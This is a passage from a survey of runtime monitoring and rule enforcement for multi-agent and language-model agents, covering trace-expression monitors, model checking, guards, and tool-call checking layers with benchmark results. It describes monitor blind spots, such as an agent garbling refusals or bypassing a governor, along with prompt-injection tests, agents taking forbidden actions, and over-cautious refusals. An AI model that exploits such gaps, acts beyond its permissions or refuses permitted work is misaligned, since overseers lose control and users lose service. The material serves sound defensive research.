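
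Krzisch and colleagues also assume that the penalty is large enough to prevent any violation that the monitors could detect. For this to work, agents would have to know, or at least suspect, which norms the monitors cover, and they could then work out which norms nobody is checking. If a town monitors drink-driving on the main road, some drivers may take the back road instead, but the model counts all the harm on the main road as prevented and none as moved elsewhere. The token system for checking website posts deals with both deterrence and evasion by choosing posts at random, so that authors cannot tell in advance which ones will escape a check.

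### Allowing for missing events

A monitor can also account for missing events when it checks the trace. In *Agent Interaction Protocols*, Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues do this by rewriting the protocol. In their example, the staff of a bookshop use both WhatsApp and email, but the monitor can read only the WhatsApp messages. The rewritten protocol no longer requires the emails, because the monitor would otherwise report their absence as a violation.

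The designer estimates how likely the monitor is to observe each type of event and sets a threshold. Events with a likelihood above the threshold stay in the protocol, those with zero likelihood are removed, and those in between become optional.

Suppose the refund shop's monitor receives 95% of the manager's approvals. With a threshold of 0.9, approvals remain compulsory, and about one correct refund in 20 causes a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.97, the protocol becomes

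request : ((((approve : ε) ∨ ε) · (refund : confirm : ε)) ∨ (refuse : ε))

The false alarms stop, but the monitor now accepts refunds made without an approval, which the shop most wanted to detect. Removing or relaxing an event can also make the monitor less able to detect violations elsewhere in the protocol. If the designer wants several monitors, removing a message may leave the messages before and after it with no agent in common, so that fewer of the divisions DecAMon finds are safe.

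Ancona and colleagues tested the rewriting on an auction and on the alternating bit protocol, with various likelihoods and thresholds. They did not measure how many violations a monitor would miss after the rewriting.

### Filling a gap with probabilities

Sometimes a monitor detects that an event has occurred but not which one. Probabilistic trace expressions, whose theory Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi set out in *Mind the Gap!*, deal with such gaps by giving each event in a protocol a probability. If the manager approves 90% of requests, the refund protocol becomes

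request[1] : ((approve[0.9] : refund[1] : confirm[1] : ε) ∨ (refuse[0.1] : ε))

Suppose the monitor observes a request, then a gap, then a refund. At the gap it creates two branches, one for an approval with probability 0.9 and one for a refusal with probability 0.1. When the refund arrives, the refusal branch fails because the protocol allows nothing after a refusal. The monitor therefore treats the missing event as an approval and continues.

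But the manager may have refused, and the payments agent may have paid anyway. The monitor would observe the same events and report no violation, because it fills gaps only with events the protocol allows. In Bulling and colleagues' terms, the monitor is not correct, since it can rule out what happened. It is still sound if it detects every gap, because it reports a violation only when no permitted event could explain the trace. If a message disappears without leaving a gap, the monitor may report a violation that never occurred.

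At the end of a run, the monitor adds up the probabilities of the remaining branches and reports the total as the probability that the agents complied. This total is hard to interpret because the method also multiplies in the probabilities of events the monitor observed. In the refund example the total is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the monitor had observed the approval directly. The total seems to measure how common such a run is more than whether the agents followed the protocol.

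Keeping every possible branch can take a lot of time and memory. *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2022) therefore divides the work among several monitors. When a later event eliminates one of a monitor's branches, that monitor tells the others which explanations of the gap are no longer possible. In the paper's example, the monitors for Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dave all register a gap, and then Bob sends Charlie a message. Bob's monitor can infer that the missing event was a message from Alice to Bob. It informs the other three, which drop their remaining alternatives.

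The researchers timed both arrangements on sets of 300 random traces. These are three of their 21 configurations:

| Independent parts of the protocol | Agents per part | Operators per part | One monitor | Several monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.64 s | 1.26 s |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 283.70 s | 4.14 s |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 1,727.26 s | 2.89 s |

The protocols suited this division because each consisted of parts that could run independently, each with its own monitor. The tests also assumed that every monitor registers each gap at the same moment, even if the missing event involves none of that monitor's agents. Ancona and colleagues call this a serious limitation because it requires the monitors to share a clock or something equivalent. All the experiments were simulations that measured speed, not how many violations the monitors missed. In a talk in June 2026, Ancona and colleagues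 presented a new syntax and semantics for the notation, with a Mars rover as the example.

The 2022 paper suggests dropping any branch whose probability falls below a threshold, so that the monitor detects errors sooner. This could expose some violations that the monitor would otherwise miss, but it could also produce false alarms, because an unusual run may still comply with the protocol.

The method suits gaps unrelated to whether the agents comply, such as those caused by an unreliable network. It offers little protection against an agent that can create gaps on purpose. If the payments agent could garble the manager's refusals before they reached the monitor, it could pay the refunds anyway, and the monitor would record each garbled refusal as an approval.

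## What can be proved before a run, and what can be stopped during it?

Even a monitor that observes everything detects a violation only once the agents have made it certain. Developers can act earlier by proving before the system starts that no run will break a rule, or by adding a component that can hold actions back.

### Model checking agents and protocols

A model checker requires a description of the states a system can start in, the moves possible from each state, and the basic statements that are true in each state. For agents, the description also has to cover their environment. MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems, has its own language for these descriptions. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, points out that developers usually do at least part of the translation into such a language by hand, with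 no guarantee that the model matches the agents.

Researchers therefore looked for ways to start from the agent's own program. Many of these programs follow the BDI model, in which an agent has beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Ancona and colleagues list work on checking BDI agents from 2003 onwards. One group restricted AgentSpeak, a BDI language, to a subset that software could translate for two existing model checkers, SPIN and Java PathFinder.

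A protocol is easier to check because its text is already a model. The refund protocol from the discussion of trace expressions has only two complete runs. One is request, approve, refund, confirm, and the other is request, refuse. Neither run has a refund before an approval, so the protocol satisfies the shop's approval rule. Costantini mentions an algorithm that checks LTL properties of trace expressions, and g-SCIFF can do similar checks on protocols written for SCIFF. The shop still needs a monitor to check whether its agents follow the protocol.

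Suppose the shop wants to check the whole system. Each order can be in one of six states (unrequested, requested, approved, refused, refunded or confirmed). Ten orders have 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million, and 20 orders have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, not counting the agents' beliefs. Some techniques reduce this growth, but Costantini reports that model checking agents still takes considerable computing power.

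The shop can't see the code of the customer's agent, but it can model the agent as able to send any message at any time. A proof would then cover every possible customer, but the model has even more states and, like any gray-box model, may cause false alarms. If an agent learns, its program may also change after the check.

### A verified platoon

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) applies model checking to vehicles that drive in a convoy. Each vehicle combines feedback controllers with a BDI agent that makes the decisions. The researchers wanted to verify the code that the vehicles would use, not a model extracted from it, so they used AJPF, a version of Java PathFinder for agent programs. AJPF explores the possible executions of an agent's code against a simplified environment. The check showed that the agent always follows the platoon's requirements and never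 intentionally chooses an unsafe option. It could still choose one unintentionally if it had a false belief about, for example, the next vehicle's position.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) reports that AJPF takes a lot of computing power and cannot check timing. The 2016 project therefore used AJPF only for the decisions of individual agents. The researchers then simplified the agent's code into an automaton and checked the platoon's timing with Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems. They planned to automate this simplification with AJPF. Without that automation, the timing result depends on whether they simplified the code correctly.

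Kamali and colleagues added a model of the space each vehicle needs to operate safely. Verifying even two manoeuvres, joining and leaving a platoon, required separate treatments of decisions, time and space. It also required access to the agents' code, which the refund shop doesn't have.

### Checking part of the model and monitoring the rest

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses what agents can achieve. For example, the formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in group Γ have a strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other agents do. If agents cannot tell all states apart but can remember what they have observed, checking such formulas is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

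Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, get partial answers by model checking some of the formula and monitoring the rest. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the manager agent can bring an order to a point from which the payments and records agents can get it confirmed:

⟨⟨manager⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨payments, records⟩⟩ F confirm

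The procedure has five steps:

1. The software finds parts of the model in which every agent can tell all the states apart. It makes two versions of each part and replaces everything outside it with one extra state. In the pessimistic version, no basic statement is true in the extra state. In the optimistic version, all of them are.
2. MCMAS checks the inner formula, ⟨⟨payments, records⟩⟩ F confirm, on these small models. If the formula holds in a state of the pessimistic version, it also holds there in the full model. If it fails in the optimistic version, it also fails in the full model.
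3. The software marks the states where the inner formula holds with a new basic statement, such as "confirmable". The question becomes ⟨⟨manager⟩⟩ F confirmable.
4. It removes the strategic operator, which leaves the LTL formula F confirmable, and generates monitors by Bauer and colleagues' method. One monitor uses the pessimistic marks and the other uses the optimistic marks.
5. The monitors check a run of the real system. Only "satisfied" from the pessimistic monitor and "violated" from the optimistic one count as conclusive.

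If an order reaches a confirmable state, the verdict is "satisfied". This proves that the shop's four agents can reach such a state together, because they have just done so. It does not prove that the next order will reach one, or that the manager can reach one alone, since the customer's agent may have had to send a photograph of the faulty goods first.

Ferrando and Malvone prove that a "violated" verdict means the agents are not guaranteed to keep the rule, since at least one run breaks it. But their main theorem also states that, when the verdict is conclusive, all the agents together can achieve the goal if and only if the verdict is "satisfied". Suppose the shop asks whether the payments agent can keep to the approval rule, and the monitor then observes an early refund. The verdict is "violated", but the agents could have kept the rule by waiting for the approval, so this is a counterexample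 to the theorem. The error in the proof is to infer from one failed run that no run succeeds.

Ferrando and Malvone tested the procedure on random models, 10,000 for each level of imperfect information, and more than 80% of the results were conclusive. A conclusive result may not answer the original question, because it may apply only to all the agents acting together, or to none of them having a strategy. The researchers had no collection of realistic models to test.

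How the time was divided between model checking and monitoring depended on how much the agents could observe. When they could distinguish almost every state, model checking took about 70% of the time. When they could distinguish none, monitoring took about 90%, because the procedure split the model into many small parts and ran monitors for each.

### Agents that check themselves

Costantini proposes that agents check their own behavior as they run, partly because a proof made beforehand may not cover what they learn later. The designer writes rules of the form

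OPERATOR(m, n; k) φ ÷ repair

where m and n are the start and end of an interval, k is the time between checks, and the operator is a word such as ALWAYS, NEVER or EVENTUALLY. If a check finds that the rule is violated, the agent carries out the repair. In one example, an agent checks every ten minutes during office hours that the temperature is between 19 and 21°C. If it isn't, the agent adjusts it with the cheapest available source of energy.

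The refund shop's payments agent could have this rule:

NEVER(9:00, 17:00; 5m) (refunded(Order), not approved(Order)) :: order(Order) ÷ recall_payment(Order)

The part after the double colon supplies the order numbers. Every five minutes during opening hours, the agent looks for an order it has refunded without approval. If it finds one, it tries to recall the payment.

Suppose the agent issues a refund at 10:01 and the approval arrives at 10:03. The checks at 10:00 and 10:05 both pass, although a monitor that followed the order of events would report a violation. Costantini acknowledges that agents can miss violations between checks and suggests checking more often or leaving a safety margin. For this rule, comparing times would work better. DALI, the agent language in which Costantini implemented the method, stores past events with time stamps, so the rule could test whether a refund is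 older than its approval.

A rule can also depend on events. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2013) gives the example of a car that should work for six months after a check-up, even on long trips, unless it has an accident. If the car breaks down without an accident, the agent should ask for free repairs under the guarantee. After an accident, the agent should contact the insurer.

It may be impossible to recall a payment, so the payments agent also needs a check that runs before it pays. Costantini provides rules that the agent consults whenever it is about to act. They can block an action that doesn't suit the agent's role or current situation.

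Checking takes time in proportion to the number of rules, so Costantini advises designers to use few rules. In a test with a queue that must not contain duplicates, a DALI program was about as fast as a plain Prolog program on small queues and faster on larger ones, up to 500 items. But the two programs stored the queue differently, and the test did not vary how often the agent checked its rules, so the result is weak evidence of how much self-checking slows an agent.

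### Can a faulty agent check itself?

The best reason to put a check inside the agent is that the check can then examine the agent's goals and plans. One of Costantini's rules makes the agent drop goals that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve. A monitor outside the agent could detect such a goal only after the goal had affected the agent's behavior.

The obvious objection is that a faulty agent may also be bad at finding its own faults. How serious this is depends on the fault:

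| Fault in the payments agent | Check inside the agent | Monitor outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts the goal of paying regular customers without approval | can detect the goal before any payment | detects the first such payment |
| It records an approval that the manager never gave | misses the fault, because it reads the same false record | detects the early refund, if it receives the manager's messages |
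| It overwrites the rule while learning | misses the fault | detects the early refund |

Schneider wrote in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that the program under control must not be able to change the monitor, and that the monitor must receive correct and complete information about what the program does. A monitor can meet both conditions even when it is built into the program. Schneider describes prototypes that insert the monitor's instructions into a program's code, where the program can neither bypass them nor access their variables.

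Costantini describes the rules as a conceptually separate layer, but the designer can write them within the agent's program, and they rely on the agent's records. They are useful against faults elsewhere in the agent, bad goals in particular. They cannot replace an outside monitor when those records may be wrong or the agent's builder may be dishonest.

### What a monitor can prevent

Schneider also worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can only halt the program. It can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

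- It observes a single run, so the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks on its own. A ban on leaking secrets may not qualify, because whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.
- It does not know what the program will do next. If it halts a run at some point, it also rules out every continuation from there, so none of those continuations may be acceptable.
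- It has to act after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show by then.

The approval rule meets all three conditions, and the monitor can halt the payments agent just before an early refund. The rule that every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation does not meet them all. Halting the agents at any point after a refund could prevent a confirmation that might still have come. Schneider gives the similar example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything else before it serves the customer, but it cannot make the provider serve, because the provider may stop.

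A monitor of this kind cannot enforce every safety property either. It can't enforce a deadline in minutes, because time keeps passing after it halts the agents. It can enforce a deadline counted in steps. For example, if a confirmation must come within three events of a refund, the monitor can let two other events pass and then block everything except a confirmation. No agent can then break the rule, but the customer may never hear about the refund. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, which let them analyse rules about time.

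### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress actions or insert its own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses such monitors, requiring that everything they let through obeys the rule and that runs which already obey it come out unchanged. A monitor can achieve this by holding back a doubtful action while pretending to carry it out, then releasing it once the run is acceptable again, similar to how databases handle transactions.

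Here is how this would work for the confirmation rule:

| Agents attempt | Monitor holds | Monitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| request | nothing | request |
| approve | nothing | approve |
| refund | refund | nothing |
| confirm | nothing | refund, then confirm |

A monitor that can only observe never reaches a verdict on this rule, but one that can hold actions back can enforce it by delaying the refund until the confirmation comes. If the confirmation never comes, the refund never goes out, so the rule holds.

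Ligatti and colleagues prove that the method works for any rule with what they call the infinite renewal property, as long as the empty run is acceptable and the monitor can decide whether any given finite run is acceptable. The property means that an infinite run obeys the rule exactly when it is acceptable at infinitely many points. All safety properties have it, and so do some liveness properties, including the confirmation rule.

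The rule can lose this property if each confirmation has to match a particular order. Suppose the shop always issues the next refund before it confirms the previous one. Every refund eventually gets its confirmation, but at least one is always outstanding, so the monitor can never release them. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with resources that a program must open and later close.

Pretending also has practical limits. If the records agent confirms only after the bank reports the payment, the confirmation will never come, because the held refund never reaches the bank. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs a reply to an email, which the monitor cannot get while holding the email back. The monitor may also be unable to insert an action, for example if it lacks the secret key needed to send a confirmation.

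### Filters in electronic institutions

Researchers on multi-agent systems built prevention into electronic institutions, environments where agents from different builders interact under common rules. In *AMELI* (2004), Esteva, Rosell and colleagues presented software that can run any such institution by interpreting its specification, so developers do not have to write new enforcement software for each one.

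Every agent in an electronic institution has a governor, a program through which all the agent's communication with the institution passes. The governor keeps a copy of the institution's current state and checks each message against the rules. It forwards valid messages to the managers of the institution and of its scenes, the separate conversations that make up the institution. It does not forward invalid messages, and they do not change the institution's state.

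In the refund shop, the payments agent's governor would block a refund message until the manager had approved the order. Many rule-checking layers around language-model agents similarly intercept tool calls before they run.

The arrangement works only if agents cannot bypass the governor. If the payments agent has its own login at the bank, it can pay without sending the institution a message. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some deeply hidden, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

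### Why the last step can be too late

Blocking each forbidden step as it comes up can leave the agents with nothing they are allowed to do. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study how to avoid this. They use a guard, which takes the history of the run and returns the next states the system may enter. An ideal guard prevents every violation, allows every compliant run and always leaves the system a permitted next state.

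One of their examples has two routes, which could represent two ways of handling a refund request. The payments agent can choose an express service, which submits the order automatically and then pays it without approval. Or it can ask the manager and wait for an answer. Once the agent has chosen the express service, it has no way back. The outcome depends on how many steps ahead the guard looks:

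| Steps ahead | Choice of express service | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | allowed | stuck after submitting the order, because the only next step is forbidden |
| 2 | allowed | stuck after choosing the service, because the guard now foresees the payment |
| 3 | blocked | the agent asks the manager instead |

A guard that looks k steps ahead can steer the agents away from a dead end if the violation is no more than k steps away. Alechina and colleagues prove that a large enough k gives perfect enforcement of the safety norms they study, if compliance is possible at all. But k may need to be as large as the number of steps in the longest path through the system that never repeats a state.

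For simpler safety norms, such as a ban on entering certain states, an algorithm can find the smallest sufficient k. Its running time grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. The designer can also use it to list in advance every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The guard then needs to look only one step ahead, because it can block any move into a listed state. In the refund example, the list contains the choice of the express service, the submitted order and the unapproved payment.

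A norm that requires something to happen eventually is harder to enforce. If the guard lets the records agent postpone a confirmation indefinitely, the agent may never send it. If the guard forces a confirmation after ten steps, it rules out compliant runs in which the confirmation comes later. A guard can enforce such a norm when compliance is possible, but in general it has to forbid some compliant runs.

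Looking ahead requires a finite model of everything the agents might do, so it has the same difficulty with hidden code as model checking. The theory also assumes that the guard can block any step. If the express service belongs to another company, the shop may not be able to stop the payment after the order is placed. The guard then has to act when the shop chooses the service, the last step the shop controls.

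## How do rule-checking layers supervise one language-model agent?

A guard can block a step only if the step passes through something the guard's owner controls. In a language-model agent, that step is the tool call. The model produces only text, which changes nothing outside the conversation until another program finds a tool call in the text and runs it. Developers can check the call before it runs without knowing why the model produced it.

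### The tool call as a checkpoint

Suppose the refund shop now runs its refund desk with a single language-model agent. The agent has three tools: ask_manager(order), which puts a request to a human manager and returns "yes" or "no"; refund(order, amount), which pays; and confirm(order), which sends the customer a receipt. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe the working of such an agent as a cycle:

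1. The program that runs the agent sends the model the conversation so far.
2. The model writes either a message or a tool call, such as refund(order = 17, amount = 50).
3. If the text contains a tool call, the program extracts the tool's name and arguments and runs the tool.
4. The program adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the cycle starts again.

A rule-checking layer works between the second and third steps, the same position a governor would have in an electronic institution. The call has labelled fields, so the layer can compare the amount with a limit without interpreting prose. The layer also keeps its own record of earlier calls and their results.

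Earlier layers checked the conversation instead. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an NVIDIA toolkit of the same name that sits between the user and the model. Developers write dialogue flows in a language called Colang. A language model restates each user message as a short standard phrase, and the software looks for a flow that begins with that phrase and takes its next step, such as declining to discuss politics. Further checks use a model to classify messages as harmful or harmless. In an early test with gpt-3.5-turbo, these checks raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to almost 99%, and also blocked 2% of harmless ones. The flows are explicit rules, but the choice of which flow applies depends on a model. A check on tool calls can avoid this dependence when the rule concerns only calls and recorded results.

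A shop could write its rules into the agent's instructions, but one frontier agent instructed this way still let forbidden calls run in 13–15% of the episodes designed to provoke them, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests (*AgentPolicyForge*, 2026).

Coding agents already ship with checks on tool calls. *ActPlane* (2026) cites the hooks in Claude Code and the approval policies in Codex as examples of deterministic pattern matching applied to tool calls.

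### Trigger, condition, response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule names an event, some conditions and a response. The shop's approval rule might look like this:

```
rule @refund_needs_approval
trigger refund
check
    !manager_approved
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger is the moment before the agent calls refund. The conditions are functions, usually in Python, that receive the user's request and the history of the run and return true or false. The rule fires only if all its conditions are true. A single rule with both conditions would stop only refunds that lacked approval and also exceeded the shop's $42 limit, so the shop needs a second rule for the limit.

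AgentSpec offers four responses. "Stop" ends the agent's whole task, and "user inspection" asks a person whether to go ahead. "Self-examination" tells the model which rule it broke and lets it plan again, while "invoke action" runs an action the rule's author prepared. Rules can also fire when the agent is about to finish, so the shop could use one to send a missing confirmation.

The language has no operators for time, so the function manager_approved has to search the history itself. If its author forgot to compare order numbers, an approval for order 17 would allow a refund for order 18, and the mistake would not be visible in the rule.

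Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand. They gave a coding agent 750 dangerous instructions from the RedCode-Exec collection. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged nothing in two of the 25 risk categories, but the agent's programs in those categories did not contain the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

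The rules stopped a household robot from completing dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories tested, down from a completion rate as high as 79% in one category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system followed the rules in all eight traffic scenarios. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the language can express remedies for known dangers, but they provide little evidence about new ones. A second experiment came closer to testing this. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the coding and robot cases, and the researchers tested them on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 96% (the share of alarms that were justified) and a recall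 of 71% (the share of dangers caught). One of the model's rules banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

### Checking while the model writes

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, makes order in time part of the rule language. The shop's rules become:

Before(refund(order = o1), True, a: ask_manager(order = o2), o1 == o2 && output(a) == "yes")

Forall(refund(amount = m), m <= 42)

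After(refund(order = o1), True, confirm(order = o2), o1 == o2)

The first rule requires the agent to have asked the manager about the same order earlier and received the answer "yes". "True" means that the rule covers every refund. The second rule sets the limit, and the third requires a later confirmation. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". The first rule becomes the statement that for every time t at which the agent calls refund, there exists an earlier time t′ at which it called ask_manager for the same order and received "yes".

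When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to check whether any finite continuation could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call, which is the same condition under which Bauer and colleagues' monitor returns "violated". A missing confirmation does not block a call at first, because it may still come. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and repeats the check. If a confirmation is still missing, the session ends with an error. *VIGIL* (2026) works similarly, with one solver query for each decision.

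If the developer can control the model's text generation, Agent-C checks each tool call before the model continues. If it rejects the call, it discards the text back to the tool's name, makes that call less likely and lets the model write another. Commercial providers do not allow this much control, so with their models Agent-C must discard the whole response and prompt again. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 42% of retail tasks within the rules with the first method and 37% with the second.

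Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C releases keeps a compliant trace compliant. Agent-C also rejects a call if the Z3 solver times out, so a timeout may delay a permitted refund but cannot allow a forbidden one.

The proof is about the trace, which may not match what people have agreed to. Some rules in the tests require the customer's explicit consent. For these, the researchers gave the agent a tool, action_confirmed, which records that the customer has agreed. Because the agent calls this tool itself, a model that misreads the customer can record consent that was never given, which then permits the next step. The service site in the aerospace demonstration could likewise report its own repair.

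The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. These are the results for its 115 retail tasks:

| Agent | Layer | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard, a model that judges each call | 77% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
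| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | none | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% |

The 100% figures are close to what the theorem guarantees, so the last column is more informative. In that column, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on 50 airline tasks, at 39% against 36%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and how they wrote them may account for some of the difference between the two systems.

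They also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of these tasks without a rule-checking layer and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C also made ordinary tasks slower, raising the average time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Agent-C's rules do not distinguish a fault in the agent from a fault in its environment, such as a breakdown of the approval service that stops the agent from finishing an order. ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, splits each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. Both are formulas in LTL on finite traces, a version of LTL for sequences that end, such as an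 agent's session.

The refund desk could use this contract:

- **Assumption:** G ¬OutHas(ask_manager, "error")
- **Guarantee:** (¬Call(refund) W OutHas(ask_manager, "yes")) ∧ G(Call(refund) → Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42)

Call is true when the agent proposes a call to the named tool. OutHas tests the tool's result, and Num reads a number from the call's arguments. OutHas is needed here because Call(ask_manager) would show only that the agent had asked. Xiao and colleagues' own version of the guarantee requires an approval to occur at some point, which would not suit a shop that turns some requests down.

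At each point, the contract has one of three values:

- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed and no later event can repair it.
- **FAIL:** the guarantee has failed in this way, but the assumption has not.
- **ACTIVE:** neither has happened.

Once a recorded session ends, an unmet guarantee also counts as FAIL if the assumption held. If the service returned an error, the contract is IDLE and the agent is not to blame. An overly demanding assumption would therefore excuse too many of the agent's failures. During a live session, ContrAgent also intervenes when an assumption fails. It can withhold a faulty result from the agent, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

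ContrAgent follows a session by keeping a formula that the remaining actions must satisfy and rewriting it after each action, much as the "next" function rewrites a trace expression. It reports a violation when the formula simplifies to "false". The formula may not simplify to "false" until after a violation has become certain, so ContrAgent can let through a call that leaves the agent no compliant way to continue.

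Before any session starts, the software also checks whether all the contracts in a library can be satisfied at once and lists the smallest sets of contracts that conflict.

### A $50 refund

Suppose a customer asks for $50 back on order 17.

| Agent's proposal | Manager has said yes | Amount is at most $42 | Contract | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask_manager(17) | not yet | no refund proposed | ACTIVE | the tool runs and returns "yes" |
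| refund(17, 50) | true | false | FAIL | ContrAgent blocks the call |
| refund(17, 42) | true | true | ACTIVE | the tool pays $42 |
| end of session | true | no refund proposed | ACTIVE | no violation |

The $50 proposal makes the second half of the guarantee false, and no later event can make it true again. ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves and removes it from the trace. If the call stayed in the trace, the contract would remain at FAIL and no later call could pass. The model receives a message with the name of the contract, the reason for the block, and sometimes a suggested next step.

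After receiving the message, the model may offer $42, as in the table, or try $50 again. It could also refund $42 and then $8, because the contract limits each refund but not the total. The shop can prevent this by adding G(Cnt(refund) ≤ 1), which uses a counter to allow only one refund per session.

A contract can also require a confirmation after every refund. A monitor for endless runs can never reach a verdict on this rule, but ContrAgent can because a session ends. If a confirmation is still missing when the agent tries to finish, ContrAgent reminds the agent, and the contract fails if no confirmation follows.

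### A live test with written procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, in which an agent must follow the standard operating procedures of seven services, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The agent used gemini-2.5-flash and received 40 tasks per service. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks the agent or the rule-checking layer correctly blocked.

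| Condition | Mean success | Mean safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91% | 32% | none |
| Model with the procedure in its prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The model alone was not given the procedure, so its 32% does not measure disobedience. The prompted model is a better comparison. It became too cautious as procedures grew longer, and its success fell from 87% on tasks with one or two constraints to 18% on those with ten or more. With contracts, success never fell below 77% or safety below 92%, whatever the number of constraints. With a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompted agent's safety dropped from 94% to 45%. The contracts kept safety at 98%, but success fell from 90% to 68% because a rule-checking layer cannot make a weak model more capable.

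These conditions favoured the contracts, which the researchers compiled from the same procedures that determine which of the benchmark's tasks count as forbidden. Few businesses have such well-organised rules from which to compile contracts.

The same contracts did less well on recorded runs, detecting 75% of the 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs by 23 models that Xiao and colleagues replayed. For 19 of the models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs. The researchers attribute the misses to violations that no contract covered. Contracts with gaps that large would probably not block 98% of forbidden tasks on every set of tasks, so the live result may depend partly on which 280 tasks were in the test.

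Two of ContrAgent's three authors, Xiao and Liu, belong to Sponsio Labs, a company that builds a rule-checking layer, and ContrAgent's code derives from the company's software. The models in its four tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may break rules more or less often, but the contracts would still give the same verdict on the same trace.

### Replayed attacks and recorded runs

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Xiao and colleagues replayed published runs rather than running the agents again, and counted an attack as stopped if a contract would have blocked one of its calls. The contracts treat a value as untrusted if it came from a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. They block calls that act on such a value, unless it belongs to the task's legitimate targets.

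One set of contracts, which used no knowledge of the attacks, cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. A second set brought the share down to 1.7%, but the researchers derived it from the recorded attacks and scored it on those same attacks. They call this figure a diagnostic, and it doesn't show how the contracts would handle a new attack. Even the first set took the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed system would not have.

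For GPT-4o, they compared the contracts with published results for other defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| Contracts written without the attacks | 11.1% | 71.8% |
| Classifier that looks for injected text | 8.0% | 41.9% |
| Model that removes unneeded tools | 6.8% | 71.8% |
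| Contracts fitted to the attacks | 0.8% | 72.6% |

Removing unneeded tools stopped more attacks than the first set of contracts, and the agent completed just as many ordinary tasks. The contracts were much faster, at 0.16 milliseconds per call compared with roughly half a second. A replay cannot show what an agent would have done after being blocked, such as finding another way to complete the task.

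The R-Judge benchmark tests whether a checker can recognise unsafe behaviour in 571 records of agents at work. The contracts, which the researchers drew from the benchmark's list of risk types, had a precision of 97% and a recall of 87%. Their F1 score, which combines the two, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, which uses a Gemini 2 model as judge, scored higher than the contracts.

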